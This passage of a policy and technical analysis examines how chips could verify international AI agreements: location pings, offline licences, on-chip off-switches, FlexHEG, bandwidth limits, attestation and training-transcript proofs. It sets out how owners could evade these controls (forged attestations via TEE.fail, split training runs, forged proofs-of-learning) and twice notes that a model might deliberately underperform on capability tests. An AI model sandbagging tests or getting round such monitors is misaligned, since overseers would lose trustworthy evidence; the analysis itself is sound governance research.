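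Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account easier to believe. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia had introduced the software in 2025 as an optional service. It is free, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists its other uses as displaying a customer's chips around the world, monitoring their health and checking their integrity cryptographically. The software judges location by combining data from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

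So tracking is clearly feasible in some form. The industry's objection that it is untested has more merit, because running the software for cooperative customers does not show that it would withstand a determined smuggler. Coverage is also small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, which is about 0.5% of the world total of 20.2 million given earlier. Its announcement included no start date, list of chip models or penalty for neoclouds that refuse. Voltgrid News adds that the software's signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the older H100.

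Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help those customers get approval to buy chips. His reaction resembles Schelling's point that a firm can gain from being easy to sue. Brass and Aarne had hoped for the same effect on a larger scale, where tracking would reduce the need for export bans on whole countries.

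In July 2026, members of Congress moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). That day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

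The text of the US defence bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. The requirements were then close to passing but not yet law.

Even if the Act passes, it will not provide mutual verification. The March version covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States. Other governments would not receive the location data either. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, has responded to fears of surveillance by saying that companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is a sensible protection for customers,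 but a rival government would have to take American companies' word for what the data contain.

### What a chip's location proves

Suppose two countries had a complete registry and shared its ping results, and every chip answered promptly from its declared site. To check the training cap, each country could calculate the most computing the other could do at each site. A site with 100 chips would hardly matter unless it worked with many others. A site with 10,000 could break the cap, but its chips would answer pings the same way whether or not it did.

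Location would help even less with the other three promises. For the inference-only promise, the registry would identify the chips that must not train, and pings might show that someone had moved them, but neither would detect training on them. For the research cap, the countries would know the total compute but not how much of it went to research. They would learn nothing about whether a deployed model was the one that passed its tests.

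The person using a chip may also be far away from it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, every ping will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The US government has begun to treat remote access as a separate problem. In November 2026, BIS issued rules on it that also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. The defence bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access.

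Pings are also better at ruling out a distant country than at confirming a particular building. If China declared a data centre in Guizhou province, a landmark server in Singapore could not show whether the chips were there or in the next province. The United States would need a trusted server on Chinese soil, within a few dozen kilometres of the data centre, and some assurance that nobody had moved it. Even then, if pings were accurate only to 20 miles, China could move registered chips to an undeclared building nearby without noticeably changing the results, and an inspector would have to count the chips on site to detect the move.

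## Licences, off-switches and bandwidth limits built into chips

A country that left an AI agreement could ignore pings and turn away inspectors, and its chips would still work. Some engineers therefore want to build the agreed limits into the chips, so that a chip stops or slows down when its owner exceeds them. Such functions, in or around an AI chip, are called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Built-in chip controls differ most from monitoring when a country withdraws from an agreement. If its chips need a fresh approval every week, and its rival has to co-sign the approval, a country that withdraws has about a week of computing left. But a government that has openly withdrawn no longer minds being caught tampering, so these controls need protection that is much harder to build than a seal that reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled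 Guarantees*, conclude that such a seal is enough for verification, but that a guarantee about future use needs a device that disables the chip before an attacker can get around it.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing works roughly like prepaid phone credit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal version:

1. A regulator writes a licence, a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The regulator signs it with a private key.
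2. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which needs no internet connection.
3. The chip checks the signature, the chip's name and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has already used.
4. The chip records the licence as used and adds the grant to its allowance.
5. Each cycle draws the allowance down. At zero the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

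*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a variant from the think tank RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles per second would use up in roughly six days. The earlier cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 45,000 of these licences to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a regulator could keep the cluster's owner under the training cap by issuing fewer. But a chip uses up its licence just as fast when serving customers as when training, so a large allowance for serving customers could also be used for training.

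Petrie proposes defences against the obvious ways to cheat. An owner might load older firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip) from before licensing began, so the chip must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and must reject old versions. Nvidia's documentation indicates that the H100 already does both. An owner might also save up licences to use after approvals stop. To prevent this, the regulator can issue new licences only after receiving a signed statement from each chip that its old ones have been used up.

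Physical attacks are a bigger problem for the firmware version. A precisely timed voltage disturbance can make some chips skip a signature check, and a design with one check gives the attacker one target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes repeating the lock thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, a small "security block", controls a simple operation that the chip needs to produce correct results. The block produces a random number, waits for a licence that signs that number, and shuts off its operation when the allowance runs out. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip in a shielded building.

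The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against eavesdropping on the circuit's power use. Even if this protection tripled the size of every block, the total would be 1.5%, so I don't expect chip area to be the deciding factor.

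An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. For 10,000 chips, that means around 50 million separate edits. A sensible attacker would instead look for a design flaw or steal the regulator's signing key, since either could unlock every chip at once. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing cryptographic methods so that breaking one would not compromise the whole system. Who should hold the keys is politically sensitive. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chips.

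### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A device has to examine a chip's work to limit training without limiting everything else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a design that puts a second, smaller processor next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. Data and instructions pass through this "guarantee processor" on their way in and out. It can sign a claim such as "this model took less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure, or block work that breaks an agreed rule. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device wipes its signing key and can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The parties can change the rules by jointly signing an update. A chip that misses its updates for too long, perhaps three months, stops working.

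Counting the operations used to build one model is hard because thousands of chips contribute and repeatedly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own count and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a list to every message, with a separate count for each chip that contributed. The receiving chip keeps the highest count it has seen for each chip and adds these counts to get the total. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such clusters already exchange.

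A developer could still split a forbidden run into permitted pieces and reload the partly trained model as "outside data". The device could require an auditor's approval for any large file from outside, or delay loading it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. The delay therefore slows this workaround considerably but doesn't prevent it.

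The enclosure is the weakest part. It has to keep attackers out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat today's best enclosures, although they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost limits how many chips a government could free from their controls. If breaking one enclosure takes a specialist laboratory a week, a government could free a few hundred chips but not a few hundred thousand. Ansari expects attacks on individual chips to scale badly and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

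### Limits on the links between chips

Large training runs need many chips that exchange data quickly, so another idea is to slow the exchange. In the "fixed set" proposal, which Ansari also reviews, a chip has fast links only to an approved group of other chips. A related proposal would hold links outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 900 for the H100's fastest links. Many finished models can run inside one group, so the limit would have little effect on most companies that run them for customers.

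Suppose two groups train a model with 100 billion weights together. At two bytes per weight, each round of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which takes 0.2 seconds to send at full speed and 200 seconds over a link of 1 gigabyte per second. If training takes 100,000 steps and the groups exchange corrections after each one, sending the data over the slower link takes about 230 days in total.

Low-communication training removes most of this delay. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups combine their changes and continue from the result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. At that rate, the 230 days in the example shrink to 11 hours. Compressing the changes would save more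 time.

The newest results are bad for bandwidth limits. In April 2026, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team showed in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that the groups need not wait for one another, and that the resulting models perform about as well as conventionally trained ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in one run the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (0.25 to 0.6 gigabytes per second), already below the proposed limit. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), from June, describes a method that cuts waiting time further by letting the copies differ slightly after each exchange.

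When a chip fails in ordinary training, the whole job may stall. Google divided the work among groups of chips to reduce these delays, not to evade restrictions. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, using eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 80%. Companies will keep improving these methods for the efficiency gains alone.

Splitting training across groups of chips makes it less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is roughly equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 groups implies that the same performance would require six times as much compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate that training algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, less than two years of progress would offset even a sixfold increase in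 compute.

Epoch AI thought that projects training models over the internet were unlikely to catch up with the leading developers this decade. The largest models trained this way by December 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading ones. Epoch AI's main reason was that loose networks of volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips. That reason doesn't apply to a government or large company under a fixed-set rule, which would already own the chips.

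Rahman finds that developers could use distributed training to exceed every current or proposed compute threshold, with clusters too small to fall under the proposed monitoring rules. The exact costs are uncertain because Rahman's estimates extrapolate well beyond published experiments. The largest of those, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Still, it seems clear to me that a bandwidth limit makes large training runs more expensive without preventing them. Rahman favours tracking chips and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. Memory is a better target because each cluster normally has to hold a full copy of the model being trained, although developers can split a copy across several clusters at some further cost.

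Bandwidth limits are even less effective against training by trial and error, because most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which needs little communication. In INTELLECT-2, a project that Epoch AI describes, the computers that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

### What exists, and how long the rest would take

Some parts of these systems are on sale. Nvidia's H100 has signed firmware and counters that record operations, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and they would be easy to tamper with. IBM and Private Machines sell security devices whose enclosures hold the top US certification for tamper protection, but nobody has adapted these enclosures to AI chips, which run hot. FlexHEG's developers have a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail.

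None of these systems exists in complete form. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip metering, off-switches and FlexHEG as plausible ideas without working prototypes, and bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative. The lead times below are counted from when manufacturers begin serious work.

| Device | What it limits | Works on existing chips? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | A chip's running time | Yes, if the manufacturer signs the update | About 1 year (Petrie) |
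| Licence in security blocks | A chip's running time | No | 2–4 years, plus time to replace older chips (Petrie) |
| FlexHEG, added on | Operations per model and other programmable rules | Yes, for example through the network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) |
| FlexHEG, built in | The same | No | 3.7–7.9 years until older chips no longer matter at the frontier (Petrie and Aarne) |
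| Link limits | Data rate outside an approved group | Not inside the chip, though rules could cap the size of clusters | No firm estimate |

If manufacturers started work on built-in FlexHEG in January 2027, it would cover frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. An agreement before then would have to rely on firmware or added hardware, which are the easiest versions to break.

The one-year estimate for firmware licences dates from April 2024, and two years later there was still no public prototype. The likely reason is that nobody with the power to require licences has done so, and outsiders cannot install them because only the manufacturer can sign the firmware. I doubt that engineering difficulty is the reason, since Petrie thought the change was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021.

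Locks also leave out chips made without them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes registering existing AI chips and watching for secret stockpiles. China could also make chips without the lock at its own factories, so in practice a lock binds only those who agree to buy chips that have it.

### What a chip can and cannot judge

A chip can enforce rules based on counting, such as limits on cycles, operations, bytes per second or days since its last approval. It can also enforce rules based on matching, such as a requirement that a file's hash be on an approved list.

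Working out what kind of job is running is less reliable. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose users were not trying to fool them. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users trying to evade detection. An owner who could see a classifier's results could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. A false alarm would halt a permitted job before anyone could investigate.

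No chip can measure danger or purpose directly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG device could run tests during training and stop if the model became too capable. They concede that a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

The devices suit some of the four promises much better than others. FlexHEG's operation counts fit the training cap closely. For the tested-model promise, Petrie raises the possibility of licences that let a chip run only specified weights, which would stop an untested model from running on that chip. The inference-only promise depends on those imperfect classifiers, unless the owner agrees to use software that cannot train models. A chip could accurately count hours for the research cap, but only after the owner had said which hours were research.

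## Hardware that reports what it is running

Firmware that checks licences or counts operations is useful only while the chip is running it. A verifier in another country cannot see whether it is, and an owner who has replaced the firmware will not admit it. With attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, which the verifier checks remotely. Unlike off-switches and FlexHEG, attestation is already on sale, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported it since the H100.

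### How attestation works

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip its private signing key, typically by burning a secret into microscopic fuses. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which vouches that the chip is genuine.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter runs first. It hashes the next piece of software, records the hash and only then starts that software, which does the same for the piece after it.
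3. As in a location check, the verifier sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the recorded hashes and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the hashes with the values it expects for approved software.

The record in step 2 is stored in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If the register holds R and the next piece of software has the hash h, the chip replaces R with the hash of R and h together. Tampered firmware cannot hide the tampering, because its hash is already in the register by the time it runs.

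Nvidia offers online services that supply the expected values, check for revoked certificates and make the comparison for the customer. A rival government would want to make the comparison itself, because relying on a verdict from Nvidia's server requires trusting Nvidia.

An attestation describes software at the moment it loads. On an ordinary server, the owner controls the operating system and could change the program in memory a second later. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The processor keeps the owner's operating system out of the protected area and encrypts its memory. Early versions protected single programs, while current ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating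 system), which allows them to hold larger models.

The protected environment can also receive secrets. It creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. A developer who is satisfied with the attestation encrypts the model's weights with that key, and only the software the attestation describes can decrypt them.

### What the signature covers

In Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell systems, the AI chip's report shows that the chip is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. The main processor, made by AMD or Intel (the two makes listed in Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*), reports what the protected virtual machine has loaded. Together, the two reports establish that genuine chips had loaded software with certain hashes by a certain time.

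How much a verifier learns from this depends on the software. If the hash belongs to a general operating system that lets the owner run any program, the verifier learns almost nothing about the work being done. To support the inference-only promise, the owner could instead load a sealed package that contains a program for serving customers, no training code and no way to add any. The verifier would read the source code, build its own copy of the package and confirm that the copy's hash matches the reported one.

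Verification depends mostly on the verifier's reading of the code, because a chip can sign attestations for dangerous or faulty software as well as for safe software. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* warns customers that the technology "does not certify a workload by itself". No number of valid attestations can show that a party has no other chips.

### A secret test of a secret model

The tested-model promise is a good fit for attestation. Developers do not want to hand their weights to testers, and testers do not want to show developers the questions, because a developer could train its model on the answers. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues designed, neither has to:

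1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A protected environment starts from a public software image and attests to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The environment runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases one overall score.
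5. It signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

Releasing only one score protects the developer, since a malicious test program could otherwise copy the weights into its results.

The same design lets customers check which model is answering them. A second protected environment serves the model, loads only weights whose hash matches the one in the log, and signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score. Comparing the hashes of stored files cannot show which model produced an answer. But the signature helps only if somebody asks for it. Models that a developer uses internally have no outside customers to ask, so the verifier would have to demand those attestations itself.

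Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on protected Amazon cloud servers that had no AI chips. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At those speeds, a test that produces 10 million tokens would take 63 days instead of 14 hours.

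Most of this penalty came from running without an AI chip; the protection itself only about doubled the running time. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with AI chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia now says inference in protected mode runs at up to 98% of normal speed, so speed is no longer a serious objection.

The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to four bits per weight to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Their system can attest that one model was made from the other, but a verifier who wants to know what the full model can do should test it directly. Even then, a model might deliberately do badly, and the environment would still sign the misleading score.

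### From one chip to a rack

A single protected chip is enough to test a small model, but checking a large training run means covering a cluster. Nvidia has extended the protected area with each generation of chips:

| Generation | Largest protected unit | Links between the AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 AI chips | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 AI chips | Encrypted |
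| Vera Rubin (NVL72) | A rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors | Encrypted |

On the H100, Nvidia removed the encryption between chips to improve performance. The Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, is the first product to protect all the processors in a rack and the links between them as one unit, according to VentureBeat. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack has since entered production.

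The cluster of 10,000 AI chips in the earlier example would fill 139 of these racks. The verifier would need to know that all 139 belong to the declared job and that nobody has connected a 140th. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that the company has a method for attesting several machines together. They also listed problems the industry has yet to solve, including how to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can substitute a report from a different machine.

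Nvidia's customers for these features include AI developers who run models in other companies' data centres and do not want the operator to copy their weights. Nvidia's latest option, Confidential Bare-Metal, gives the developer full control of a dedicated machine and shuts out the hosting company. But under an agreement between states, the verifier needs to check the developer, which may also own the data centre.

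### Attacks by someone who has the machine

In October 2025, researchers showed how a server's owner could forge its attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had priced a similar set-up at about $170,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign false attestations. AMD's protection was also vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) noted that two other attacks had come out only weeks before.

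The team also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI jobs with no protection. They did this without breaking the Nvidia chip, by presenting a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. Nertney and Gilson want to prevent this kind of substitution. The published attack may not carry over to Vera Rubin racks, because they use Nvidia's own main processors, but that doesn't show they would withstand a similar effort.

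AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its product is not meant to stop physical attacks and that the company plans no mitigation. SC Media reported that Intel took the same position. Intel also indicated that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

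The vendors' position makes sense for most of their customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company worries about hackers and other tenants, and can trust the company to guard the building. A state cannot trust the owner of a rival's data centre in this way, because the owner may be the one tampering with the machines. The owner can work on a machine for months, practise on identical ones and get help from national laboratories.

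The usefulness of a stolen key depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts any key with a valid certificate, a key extracted from one server can be used to sign reports for a whole data centre. If it accepts only keys in the chip registry, and notices when one key is used to report more work than one machine could do, the owner has to extract a key for every machine it wants to misrepresent. Chuang and colleagues describe similar defences that some users have begun to adopt, such as location checks and lists of individual processors known to be in secure places.

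Attestation can reduce the number of things inspectors have to check, but a treaty that relied on it would still need them to confirm that sites are secure. With seals, cameras and occasional inspections, a cheating owner would have to open thousands of servers without leaving a trace. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI agreements, as it is for nuclear inspection, because no hardware can be made secure against a state.

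### Trusting the factory

Attestations can be faked without opening a chip. Whoever controls the manufacturer's root key, which signs all its certificates, can certify a program on an ordinary computer as a genuine chip, and the program's attestations would pass every check. If American data centres attested with Nvidia chips, China would have to trust that the US government could not make Nvidia issue false certificates. The United States would have the same concern about Huawei chips in Chinese data centres.

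The hardware could also contain a hidden flaw. Ilhan and colleagues (2026) surveyed methods for verifying a chip's design and manufacture and, according to Cankaya and colleagues' summary, found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur might insert a malicious circuit into a design block that the chipmaker buys from a supplier, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or replace a piece of silicon inside the finished package. No update could repair these changes after the chips shipped.

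One partial remedy is to use hardware from both sides. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an audit can run separately on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from the vendor it trusts. The United States and China could run a test once on an American chip and once on a Chinese one. But a leak in either chip would expose the weights and the test questions, so the parties would gain confidence in the score but have weaker protection for their secrets. Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to monitor a data centre that doesn't require a processor both sides trust.

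### Cryptography that cannot be replaced

Attestation is reliable only if nobody can forge a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether these include the ones AI chips use to sign attestations.

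Chips are a particular worry because some of their cryptography is permanent. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and start-up code that attestation depends on) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some equipment may therefore need replacing.

Someone who broke the signature method itself could work out private keys from public ones. They could then impersonate any device listed in a registry of public keys, without opening a server or disturbing a seal. Older attestations would be safer if the verifier had stored their hashes before the break and the hash method was still sound, because a forger could write new reports but could not insert them into that record.

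Keeping a weakness secret also creates a diplomatic problem. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their discoveries and are withholding their methods, which is sensible while everyone else is still exposed. But a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether the US could already forge the signatures in a proposed treaty, and the US could not convincingly deny it. The companies observed that laboratories outside the US are doing this research too, so American negotiators could suspect China of the same thing.

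The usual advice is to build systems that can change cryptographic algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness. Changing algorithms is harder in a chip than in a web browser. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older method. Petrie's off-switch blocks, as Ansari describes them, stay small by using compact circuits for an older method, and they keep the public keys in permanent memory. Converting them to a post-quantum method would require a new and probably larger design. If a root of trust can be updated, whoever signs the update can replace the root, so rivals would want to approve each update jointly.

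Newer algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK, but the result strengthens the case for Petrie's suggestion of mixing cryptographic methods, for example by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics.

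More capable AI would probably find ordinary software flaws long before it broke every signature scheme. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Attested software is an unusually convenient target because the owner knows exactly which version the verifier accepts and can search it for flaws in private. If an attack takes over the program after it has loaded, the recorded hash still matches.

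The verifier can use AI to look for the same flaws, but under an agreement about frontier AI, the party under inspection may have the strongest models. Accepting each version of the software for only a few months would limit how long a secret flaw stays useful, but the two sides would then have to examine and approve a replacement several times a year.

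## Proving how a model was trained

Attestation identifies the software that a chip has loaded, but the training cap applies to models. To check it, a verifier needs evidence that a model's weights came from running specific code on specific data with a specific amount of compute. The same evidence could show whether a developer had trained a model on, for example, code for breaking into computers.

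A verifier can learn very little about how a model was trained from the finished model. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes whether its training took 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>26</sup>. A verifier can measure the model's abilities, but a model trained with a good algorithm and little compute may score as well as one trained with a poor algorithm and a lot of compute. Tests of ability can also miss deliberate tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered the training of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, to change its predictions in ten chosen cases. All ten predictions changed, while accuracy on the whole test moved by only 0.024 percentage points.

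The main proposals rely on records that the developer makes during training. A training transcript contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the training steps that follow it and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The verifier can also use the number of steps to work out how much compute the run took. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier repeats only a sample of the steps.

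### Shavit's scheme

A transcript is useful only if the developer cannot leave out the runs it wants to hide. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tying transcripts to the chips themselves:

1. A registry lists every AI chip and its owner.
2. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the firmware pauses a chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy where the owner cannot change it.
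3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run and gives the verifier the transcript's hashes.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching copy and the transcript that explains it. The two sides check the transcript on a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier learns only whether it is genuine and whether the run kept to the rules.

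The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when one was coming could swap in harmless weights just before it. Each snapshot covers only a fragment of a large model, since the model is spread over many chips. But a fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

Suppose the cap is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that much. Snapshots from the first half of the run could also have come from a run that stopped at the cap, so only those from the second half are incriminating. At full speed, the second half occupies about 3,900 chips for 30 days, and about 95% of them will take at least one snapshot. By the same sampling arithmetic as before, inspecting a little over 60 random chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least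 one chip with an incriminating snapshot.

Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days show how strongly the workload depends on the size of the run:

| Compute beyond the cap | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (as much as GPT-3 took) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
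| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Faster chips make a forbidden training run harder to catch, because the run needs fewer of them. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The world now has about twice as many frontier AI chips, so the number of inspectors might double, which would still be small for an organisation with this task.

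The scheme makes demanding assumptions: that the registry is complete, that owners cannot disable the logging without leaving visible damage, and that large training runs will continue to need specialised chips. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise it. He would therefore exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would not cover them.

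The scheme also assumes that a false transcript is hard to make. Shavit left this as an open problem, and later work has solved only parts of it.

### Forged proofs and missing data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of checking a transcript by repeating parts of it, to help developers prove that a stolen model was theirs. The owner would save a checkpoint every few steps and record which data they used. A judge would repeat the steps that changed the weights most, on the theory that a forger's fake steps would be unusually large. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

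In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that forging a proof could take much less computation. Their forgeries worked because the verifier tolerated small differences between honest runs and chose which training steps to repeat by a predictable rule. They concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

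Verifying a treaty is harder than settling a dispute over who owns a model. A model thief has only the final weights and wants to avoid the cost of training, whereas a government that breaks a treaty has the true training transcript to work from and may be willing to spend twice the cost of training on a convincing false one.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to make false transcripts harder to construct. The developer hashes every item of training data and uses the combined hashes to generate both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. The developer therefore cannot choose convenient starting weights. Changing a single item also changes the whole order, which makes it hard to find a second dataset that would lead to the same model.

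They also found a way to test whether a model had trained on the declared data. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the transcript is true, the advantage for each batch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. Testing 1% of the data, together with the check on its order, takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The pattern appeared in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and more clearly in models with up to a billion weights.

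The memorisation test works well for catching a developer that claims to have used data it did not use. It cannot find data that the developer kept secret, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Repeating the part of the training that used the secret data would expose it, and a large amount leaves a suspicious jump in the weights. But a modest amount in a few parts of the training would go undetected.

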